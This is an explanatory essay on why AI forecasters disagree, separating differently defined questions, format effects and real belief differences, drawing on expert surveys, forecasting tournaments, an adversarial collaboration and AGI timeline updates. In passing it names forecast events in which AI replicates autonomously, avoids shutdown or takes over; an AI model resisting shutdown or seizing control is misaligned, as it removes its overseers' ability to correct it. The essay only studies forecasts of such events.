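# How much disagreement among AI forecasters comes from differently understood questions

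## What it means for two forecasts to disagree

AI forecasting means estimating the dates and probabilities of future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the year when machines will match people at most work or the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers, company heads, experienced forecasters and members of the public have all made forecasts, and their estimates differ widely. Some people expect human-level AI this year, and others not until the next century. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from about one in a thousand to one in five. The estimates differ partly because people hold different beliefs about the world, partly because they understand the same question differently, and partly because the same people would give another answer if the question were asked in another form.

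Two forecasts can give different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as capable as a person across most mental work, and still be compatible if they define AGI differently. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years after that, between about 2031 and 2034. He defines minimal AGI as able to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and full AGI as covering the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Without these definitions, his two forecasts would look contradictory.

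For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree first agree on what evidence would bear on their dispute and then work together. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), gave a median of 0.12%. Both groups used the same written definition of existential catastrophe, so nobody could hold both numbers at once. The definition covered human extinction, or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the world economy under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million for at least a million years.

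### The parts of a question

An operationalization is the specific, checkable event, date and conditions that forecasters use in place of a vague idea. Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a question's answer is yes or no. Two operationalizations of the same idea can differ in at least six ways: the event, the deadline, whether feasibility is enough or adoption is required, the background assumptions, who judges the outcome, and what kind of average a stated date is.

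Two events that a journalist could fairly call "human-level AI" can arrive at quite different times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two such events. The first, "Superhuman AI Researcher", is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters thought the first would likely arrive in 2027. Their probabilities that the second would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

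Deadlines can also be ambiguous. "By 2028" can mean before that year begins or before it ends, and a year alone doesn't specify the month. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed its members' old forecasts, it had to read "2030" as the middle of 2030. Half a year matters a good deal to someone choosing between 2027 and 2028, though hardly at all for a forecast about 2100.

A machine may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, collects forecasts from researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question is only about ability. It concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues)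 reports that the definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated a forecast that estimated ability and adoption separately. It gave a 25% chance that by 2027 an AI would be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a separate estimate of how long AI would then take to spread through half of them. Someone who took the 25% as the chance that AI would have replaced most office workers by 2027 would have badly misread the forecast.

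People can easily quote a forecast without its background assumptions. AI Impacts told respondents to assume, for HLMI, that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their numbers are therefore conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else does or doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance if nobody slows down, but also thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would certainly prevent the milestone from being reached in time. The forecaster's unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the same person could report either number without changing their mind.

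Someone must also decide whether the event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their groups whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. They also asked participants for the year by which they themselves expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the primary force shaping the future. An outside body's finding would give everyone the same answer to the first question, but each participant judges the second, so two people could watch identical events and settle it decades apart.

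Lastly, a single date can summarise a forecast in several ways. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, the mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability. Imagine a forecaster who puts 40% on 2028 and 20% each on 2031, 2045 and 2090. The mode is 2028, the median is 2031 and the mean is 2044. (If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, there is no mean at all.)

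*AI 2027* centred on 2027 because Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, considered that the most likely year (his mode). His median had already moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten noted in *Introducing AI 2027*. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer dates based on medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but counting from 2027 overstates the shift by about a year.

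### Three sources of a gap

These are all cases of question mismatch, where two forecasts differ because they are about different events, dates or conditions, whether or not the forecasters notice. Legg noticed the mismatch between his two dates, but readers of the newspapers' comparison missed the one it contained.

Answer instability is a different case, in which the event stays the same but the answers change with the form or order of the questions. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave all respondents the same definition of HLMI but randomly split them between two question formats. Half named the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave a probability for each of several fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who named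 probabilities. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two halves held such different beliefs beforehand. The result is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter.

Two people have a belief difference when they understand a question in the same way and still give it different probabilities. This is what most people mean by disagreement. The 20% and 0.12% forecasts are the best candidate for an example in the field.

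The three are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies. Clearer wording fixes a mismatch. Instability calls for better ways of eliciting a number from people, such as asking the question in more than one form and letting them reconcile conflicting answers. Only evidence or argument can narrow a difference in belief. Applying a remedy to the wrong source wastes effort and can mislead. Someone who took the 17 and the 34 years for the views of two schools of thought would look for the arguments that divide them and find none. Someone who tried to close the gap between the skeptics and the concerned with yet another definition of catastrophe would probably get the same two numbers back.

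Gaps between real forecasts often come partly from different beliefs and partly from different readings of the question, and an outsider can't always tell which is responsible. ESPAI respondents put the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, more than sixty years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues leave open whether this gap is a framing effect or respondents took the two to be different events.

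### Verbal disputes and the barred word

Philosophers have an older version of the same problem, and the standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but whether he went round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He did if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

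In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises entirely because of that disagreement. The same sentence can produce a verbal dispute or a factual one, depending on who is disagreeing. Many disputes are partly verbal. Chalmers also deliberately counts cases in which both parties mean to follow their community's usage but one of them is mistaken about it. This matters for surveys, because a respondent may have another meaning in mind even when a printed definition fixes the official one.

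Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is verbal that doesn't require the parties to define the contested word, which people often do poorly. The parties stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about. The sentence must be part of the original dispute, in the sense that settling it either way would, if they are reasonable, settle the original too. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. Otherwise it was wholly verbal, apart from rare cases in which the language has no other words for the matter. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, the parties stop using that as well and repeat the test. For example, two people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about what he did with a knife, while two people who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet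 may have nothing left to argue about once they drop "planet".

"AGI" is an obvious word to bar. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had estimated that year that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Huang had given no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up, and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Huang and Hassabis could accept these and all other published scores and still disagree about what "AGI" means.

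To test whether Huang and Hassabis disagree about machines, we can consider questions that don't use the word "AGI". Can Astra do the mental tasks that most people typically do? Can it complete eight of the ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, two writers on AI, proposed as strong evidence of generality? Could it devise a new scientific theory? Huang and Hassabis disagree about machines only if they would answer at least one such question differently. If they would differ on the scientific theory, that question is a better topic than AGI. Huang's remark has too little detail to show whether they would.

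For rival definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the barred word with numbered versions of it. Let AGI₁ be Legg's minimal AGI and AGI₂ his full AGI. Legg's even chance of AGI by 2028 and Hassabis's forecast of two to three years seem to agree. But Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed testing for it by asking whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity. That is much closer to AGI₂, which Legg expected in the early 2030s. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. Differences in definition can therefore hide a gap between forecasts as well as create one.

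By contrast, the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration persists under this test. Rosenberg and colleagues had in effect barred "existential catastrophe" by replacing it with extinction and with thresholds for output and population, and the gap remained. One could also bar "cause", but it seems unlikely that much of the gap depends on that word, given that the groups spent eight weeks on the question and could summarise each other's arguments well.

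The test assumes that each forecaster has a settled view to uncover, but a respondent whose answer moves by 17 years with the question's format may not have one. Barring the disputed words can separate a mismatch in how the question is understood from a difference in belief, but detecting unstable answers takes an experiment. There is also a risk of calling disputes verbal too readily. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. Doing that to a partly verbal dispute would also dismiss the disagreement about the world.

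### Measuring a gap

Measuring how much of the gap between two forecasts comes from each source requires a scale. Percentage points work badly for small probabilities, and the usual alternative starts from odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

The concerned group's median of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. The skeptics' median of 0.0012 gives odds of 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about one to 832. The medians are about 20 percentage points apart, but the concerned group's odds are 208 times the skeptics'. The log-odds gap is the difference between the logarithms of the odds. In base ten these are −0.60 and −2.92, so the gap is 2.3, where each whole unit is a factor of ten in the odds.

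| Two probabilities | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds | Log-odds gap (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 20% and 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 | 2.3 |
| 1.2% and 0.12% | 1.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Log-odds are the natural scale for measuring evidence. By Bayes' rule, a skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence 208 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not to reach 20%. Percentage points are better for measuring stakes, because expected losses grow in proportion to probability. The choice of scale changes how much of the disagreement is attributed to wording. If better wording moved the skeptics from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group stayed at 20%, it would close about 5% of the gap in percentage points and 43% of the gap in log-odds.

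### Three views of the spread

Besides ESPAI, much of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the adversarial collaboration. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's account of the panel's ninth wave, describes a question about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a far lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

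People who have studied such forecasts disagree about which source of the spread matters most. Some think forecasters are mostly answering different questions, so the spread should shrink once everyone is given the same event, deadline and conditions. Others think the disagreement is real and would expect most of it to remain after careful definitions and long discussion, as it did between the skeptics and the concerned. A third group thinks answers depend heavily on the question's format, so forecasts should change when only the format changes, even among people who read the same definition.

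## The view that forecasters are mostly answering different questions

Those who attribute most of the spread in forecasts to question mismatch start from the fact that "AGI", "transformative AI" and "human-level AI" have no agreed operational definitions. The events that people use to define these terms can arrive years apart, so forecasters with identical beliefs about the future could still give different years for "AGI". In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that debates over whether we "already have AGI" are unproductive. She proposes forecasting a clearer event, the arrival of a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years.

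"Transformative AI" can be an easier milestone than human-level AI or a much harder one, depending on how it is defined. Cotra had earlier used the term for software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That is an easier milestone than HLMI, because machines that merely complement human workers could bring it about. In a survey after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute instead defined transformative AI as bringing a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. The same survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) reports that superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI only 3.8%.

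Definitions also vary within a single document. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers LEAP's eighth wave, defines AGI in the main text as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote as outperforming the best human. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) both as able to automate all white-collar work and as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Most white-collar work doesn't need a top expert, so an AI might automate the work well before it outperformed top experts.

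Even one person's record can mix several events. The AI Futures Project reconstructed Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI medians back to 2018 from forecasts about human-machine parity, HLMI, a "point of no return", the automation of 99% of remote jobs, and AGI itself. Drawing a single line through those points assumes that they all refer to roughly the same event. Readers also equate events that are less alike. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that experts give AGI much later dates than company heads do, and cited a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that all human jobs would be automated by 2116. That date is for FAOL, which the same researchers put more than sixty years after HLMI.

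### Current forecasts and the events they date

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two main AGI questions, and both ask when a single system will pass a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a Turing test (passing for human in conversation), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do school mathematics, and learn an Atari game. For "general AI", it must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify it as a machine, answer questions from many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems, and assemble a model car. The newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reported the forecast dates for both.

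The Decoder reported that Shane Legg gave minimal AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 he changed his forecast to a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes the four easier tests | February 2028 |
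| Metaculus, February 2026 | "General AI": one system passes the four harder tests, including assembling a model car | July 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that a commercial AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
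| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
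| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI: handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities, perhaps tested by deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911 | Two to three years away |

Some of these differences clearly arise because the forecasts are about different events. Metaculus users put general AI more than five years after weakly general AI, and Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Whether forecasts seem to have changed can also depend on the event. Hadshar reports that in October 2022 Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in 2028 and general AI in 2040. By February 2026, the date for general AI was about seven years earlier, but the date for weakly general AI was still 2028.

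A difference in definition can explain a gap between two dates only if the harder event has the later date. For LEAP and the AI Futures Project, the event that requires more ability has the earlier date. TED-AI must beat top experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project expects it around the end of 2027 or soon after, while LEAP's experts expect their easier version around 2050. Giving both groups the same standard of ability should therefore widen the gap.

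Unlike TED-AI, the LEAP question requires that the system be on sale, that its cost stay under a limit, and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress, and it published its forecast six months later, after METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. These differences could account for several years of disagreement, but it would be surprising if they accounted for more than twenty. The later evidence can't be the main explanation, because Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was already about July 2029 in April 2026, when the LEAP survey opened.

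Hadshar's comparison of the XPT with Metaculus supports the same conclusion. XPT forecasters predicted when one system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an Atari game. Hadshar ranks this "advanced AI" as harder than Metaculus's weakly general AI and easier than its general AI. In October 2022, a Metaculus user who accepted both of the site's dates would therefore have put advanced AI between 2028 and 2040, while the XPT's superforecasters put it in 2060. The definitions leave at least twenty years of that gap unexplained, unless some forecasters were answering the spirit of the question rather than its wording.

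Even close colleagues can base their forecasts on different unstated assumptions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but "some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite." The team then decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had worked on the same model for months, so strangers who exchange dates on social media probably make different assumptions even more often.

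### One forecaster, several definitions

When forecasters predict dates for different events, it is hard to tell whether the dates differ because of the forecasters' definitions or their beliefs. A more useful test is to vary the definition for a single forecaster by having that person date several milestones. The differences between those dates can't come from disagreement between people. We can then compare them with the differences between several people's dates for the same milestone.

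The AI Futures Project has published forecasts that allow a small version of this test. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both forecast when TED-AI and an earlier milestone, Automated Coder, will arrive. Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's TED-AI median comes from the team's exchange with a reader in the comments on the update. Lifland's is approximate because it is inferred from his previous median, January 2035, and the team's report that its TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half closer.

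| Medians in April 2026 | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Gap between milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | 1 year |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | about mid-2033 | about 3 years |
| Gap between forecasters | 2 years | about 4 years | |

The forecast date shifts by one to three years between milestones and by two to four years between forecasters. Who makes the forecast therefore matters at least as much here as how the milestone is defined, though two forecasters and two milestones are too few to conclude much about the field. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland to different estimates of the quantities in their shared model and different intuitions about how soon coding agents will be good enough.

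Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecasts dates for a wider range of milestones. A summary of his April 2026 post, *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, gives his median for parity in AI research as early 2031. Parity here means that AI developers would lose less by firing all their human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median is mid-2032 for TED-AI and late 2034 for parity in conflict and in the whole chain of AI production. His date therefore varies by more than three years depending on the definition, about as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland differ over TED-AI. Greenblatt calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), so the gaps between his milestones are probably rough too.

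The XPT gives a quite different result. Its superforecasters gave advanced AI an even chance by 2060, and therefore at least an even chance by 2070. They gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, which means odds at least 25 times lower, a log-odds gap of at least 1.4. Superforecasters and experts differed much less on a single definition. For AGI by 2070, experts gave 25% and superforecasters 13%, a factor of 2.2 in the odds, or a log-odds gap of 0.35. For transformative AI by 2070, experts gave 16% and superforecasters 3.8%, a factor of 4.8, or a gap of 0.68. On these figures, the definition mattered far more than which group was answering.

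This is the best evidence for the view, but it compares forecasts that were collected differently. The forecasts of advanced AI came from the tournament, where participants worked in teams and had incentives for accuracy. The other probabilities came from the survey afterwards, which had neither. More people answered the survey than had forecast advanced AI, although Hadshar found the same 2060 median among those who did both. Some survey answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. That inconsistency is tiny compared with a factor of 25, but Hadshar also notes that direct questions about AGI produced later dates than indirect ones, and that effect could be much larger. Some of the factor of 25 may therefore come from unstable answers.

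The two tests probably give different results because the milestones in one are much closer together than those in the other. Automated Coder and TED-AI are both levels of skill at cognitive work, and progress towards one is also progress towards the other. Advanced AI requires one system to pass four tests in a laboratory, whereas the XPT survey's transformative AI requires the world economy to grow at a rate it has never reached. Someone could expect a system to pass those four tests in 2030 and still doubt that the economy will ever grow that fast. How much of a gap between forecasts comes from definitions therefore depends heavily on which definitions the forecasters use.

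### What "two-year timelines" means

Forecasters often shorten a range of possible dates to a phrase such as "two-year timelines". One person may mean a median and another a mode. A third may think there is only a 20% chance of arrival within two years, but consider that enough to plan around. People who use the same phrase may therefore hold very different distributions.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centred its scenario on a modal (most likely) year. Astral Codex Ten, however, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that events would move more slowly in four out of five futures. Lifland said in August 2026 that the team had tried to describe what was most likely, but added that one could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever" (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)).

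The project's later model could report either the median of its simulated arrival dates or the single date that results from setting every input to its median, and the two can differ significantly. By default, the website displayed the second kind of date, using Lifland's inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers misread this number too, presenting it as Kokotajlo's view.

A mean raises a further problem because it requires a date for every possible outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of never arriving and, if it does arrive, will do so in 2045 on average. The mean would be 0.9 × 2045 + 0.1 × the year of an event that never happens. If we treat that year as infinite, the mean is also infinite, however small the chance of "never". Otherwise, the mean is undefined. A median still exists as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%.

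Legg's 2009 forecast shows that the choice matters even when a mean exists. AIgazine's *AGI Probability Forecast From 2009 Points to 2028 Timeline* reports that his most likely dates were in the mid-2020s, while his expected value, or mean, was closer to 2028. The few outcomes in the far future make the mean later without changing the mode.

LEAP avoids the problem by asking two questions, whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if so, when, but the answers can still be misread. The experts' median of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Their overall chance reaches 50% when AGI has arrived in 62.5% of those cases, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median about halfway between, in 2057 or 2058. This is only approximate because it treats the group's medians as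 one person's forecast. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 if AGI arrives, or about 20% overall, so someone could honestly quote 2039, 2050 or 2058 from the same set of answers.

Companies sometimes give a date with no probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt writes that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but that other statements from the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sound more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He assumes they meant about 50%.

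Greenblatt then replaced "powerful AI" with criteria that could be checked. Such a system should be able to automate virtually all AI research, the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories in the relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He gave about a 6% probability that it would exist by early 2027. If he read Anthropic correctly, their odds differed by a factor of about 16 once the definition, date and probability were explicit. That is a log-odds gap of 1.2, nearly as large as the gap the XPT's superforecasters produced by changing definitions.

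### Definitions that carry beliefs

Critics of the mismatch view can point out that people choose their definitions for reasons. The AI Futures Project tracks the automation of AI research because its members think much more powerful AI would follow soon afterwards. Someone who expects shortages of chips, factories and robots to hold AI back would see the same milestone as an early step, and would rather forecast economic growth or Cotra's self-sufficient AI. Hassabis's test with the physics of 1911 makes most sense if doing existing work well is weak evidence of being able to discover things. Telling these people to settle on one definition would only hide their disagreement about which abilities matter and what would follow from them.

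Forecasts of benchmark scores give the critics some support. The research group Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on AI benchmarks than people who expected it later. A score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, can't be defined in many different ways, so these people apparently did disagree about how quickly AI would improve. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also explains that two people can forecast the same scores and still give HLMI different dates, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards it. Epoch describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

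Defenders of the view can reply that a belief hidden in a definition is easier to examine when forecasters are asked about it separately. If one person forecasts when AI research will be automated and another forecasts when AI will be self-sufficient, both can also forecast how many years will separate the two. Kokotajlo and Lifland have done something similar with their disagreement about how long superintelligence will take to follow Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project traces most of this disagreement to one number in their model, the rate at which AI improves at "research taste", or judging which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo's median for it is 3.0 and Lifland's is 2.1, and replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthens the interval from 1 year to 1.75 years. They can now investigate that rate, which is a narrower question than the date of AGI.

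Some mismatches don't reflect beliefs about AI. The XPT's superforecasters didn't choose the definitions of advanced AI, AGI or transformative AI, yet they gave very different answers for each. The newspapers that confused a mode with a median weren't expressing a view about AI progress, and the AI Futures Project's members hadn't given much thought to whether their dates allowed for a slowdown. Better questions would remove mismatches like these without hiding any disagreement.

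The view that forecasters are mostly answering different questions is less convincing when they have already agreed on which event to forecast. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never happen. They argue about humanoid robots, the profit motive and the practical knowledge that skilled workers have never written down.

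## The view that the disagreement is real

Cotra and Lee had agreed on one event and still expected very different futures. Those who think that most of the spread in forecasts comes from different beliefs consider this normal. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this view twice on the question of whether AI will destroy humanity, first in the XPT and then in the adversarial collaboration that followed it.

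### The persuasion tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the XPT. They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, in what Hadshar describes as a four-stage deliberative process. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to engage with people they disagreed with.

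The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. In odds, the groups differed by a factor of about 6 on catastrophe and 8 on extinction. Extinction leaves less to interpret than catastrophe, so one would expect a smaller gap on extinction if the gap came mainly from different readings of the questions, but it was slightly larger.

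Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every other extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear war. Part of the difference may therefore come from a general tendency unrelated to AI, although the gap was much larger for AI. Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much.

Several readers thought that the tournament gave participants too little chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the organisers say that their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. Another participant, Damien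 Laird, said that people commented less as the months went on. On this account, the two groups might have agreed if they had properly heard each other's arguments.

### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the adversarial collaboration partly to test that idea. It ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and they kept it small to give each participant more support. The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group.

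Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics began by reading the case for concern, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the main question.

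The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined the catastrophe as extinction or a lasting collapse. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, half working on global health and half on long-run risks, believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count. People could still argue about odd cases, but these could hardly account for the gap.

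| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the two groups' medians had shrunk by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but in log-odds it had shrunk by only about 8%, from 2.5 to 2.3.

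Little of that small movement came from the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, gave policy as the reason: OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no explanation. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

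The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided AI researchers or forecasters are in general. The evidence for real disagreement is that the gap persisted. If anything, selecting people this way made some convergence likely, since people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time.

The sample is also very small, with eleven people on each side. Each group's median is one person's forecast, so a shift from 25% to 20% could depend on one or two participants. The gap between the groups is more reliable, because no choice of members from the two groups would have reversed it. The finer results, including the ranking of cruxes, are much less reliable, and many of those differences could be due to chance.

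A more serious worry is that participants may have been defending positions rather than weighing arguments. The skeptics had already gone on record in the XPT, and everyone knew which side they were on. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they leave open how far motives other than finding the truth shaped either group's views. Stubbornness seems common in other disputes too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own adversarial collaborations had shifted anyone's beliefs, and about 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. A failure to converge over eight weeks is therefore weaker evidence of a deep dispute about AI than it first appears. But stubbornness doesn't support the mismatch view either, because someone who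 sticks to a forecast out of pride is still answering the same question as everyone else.

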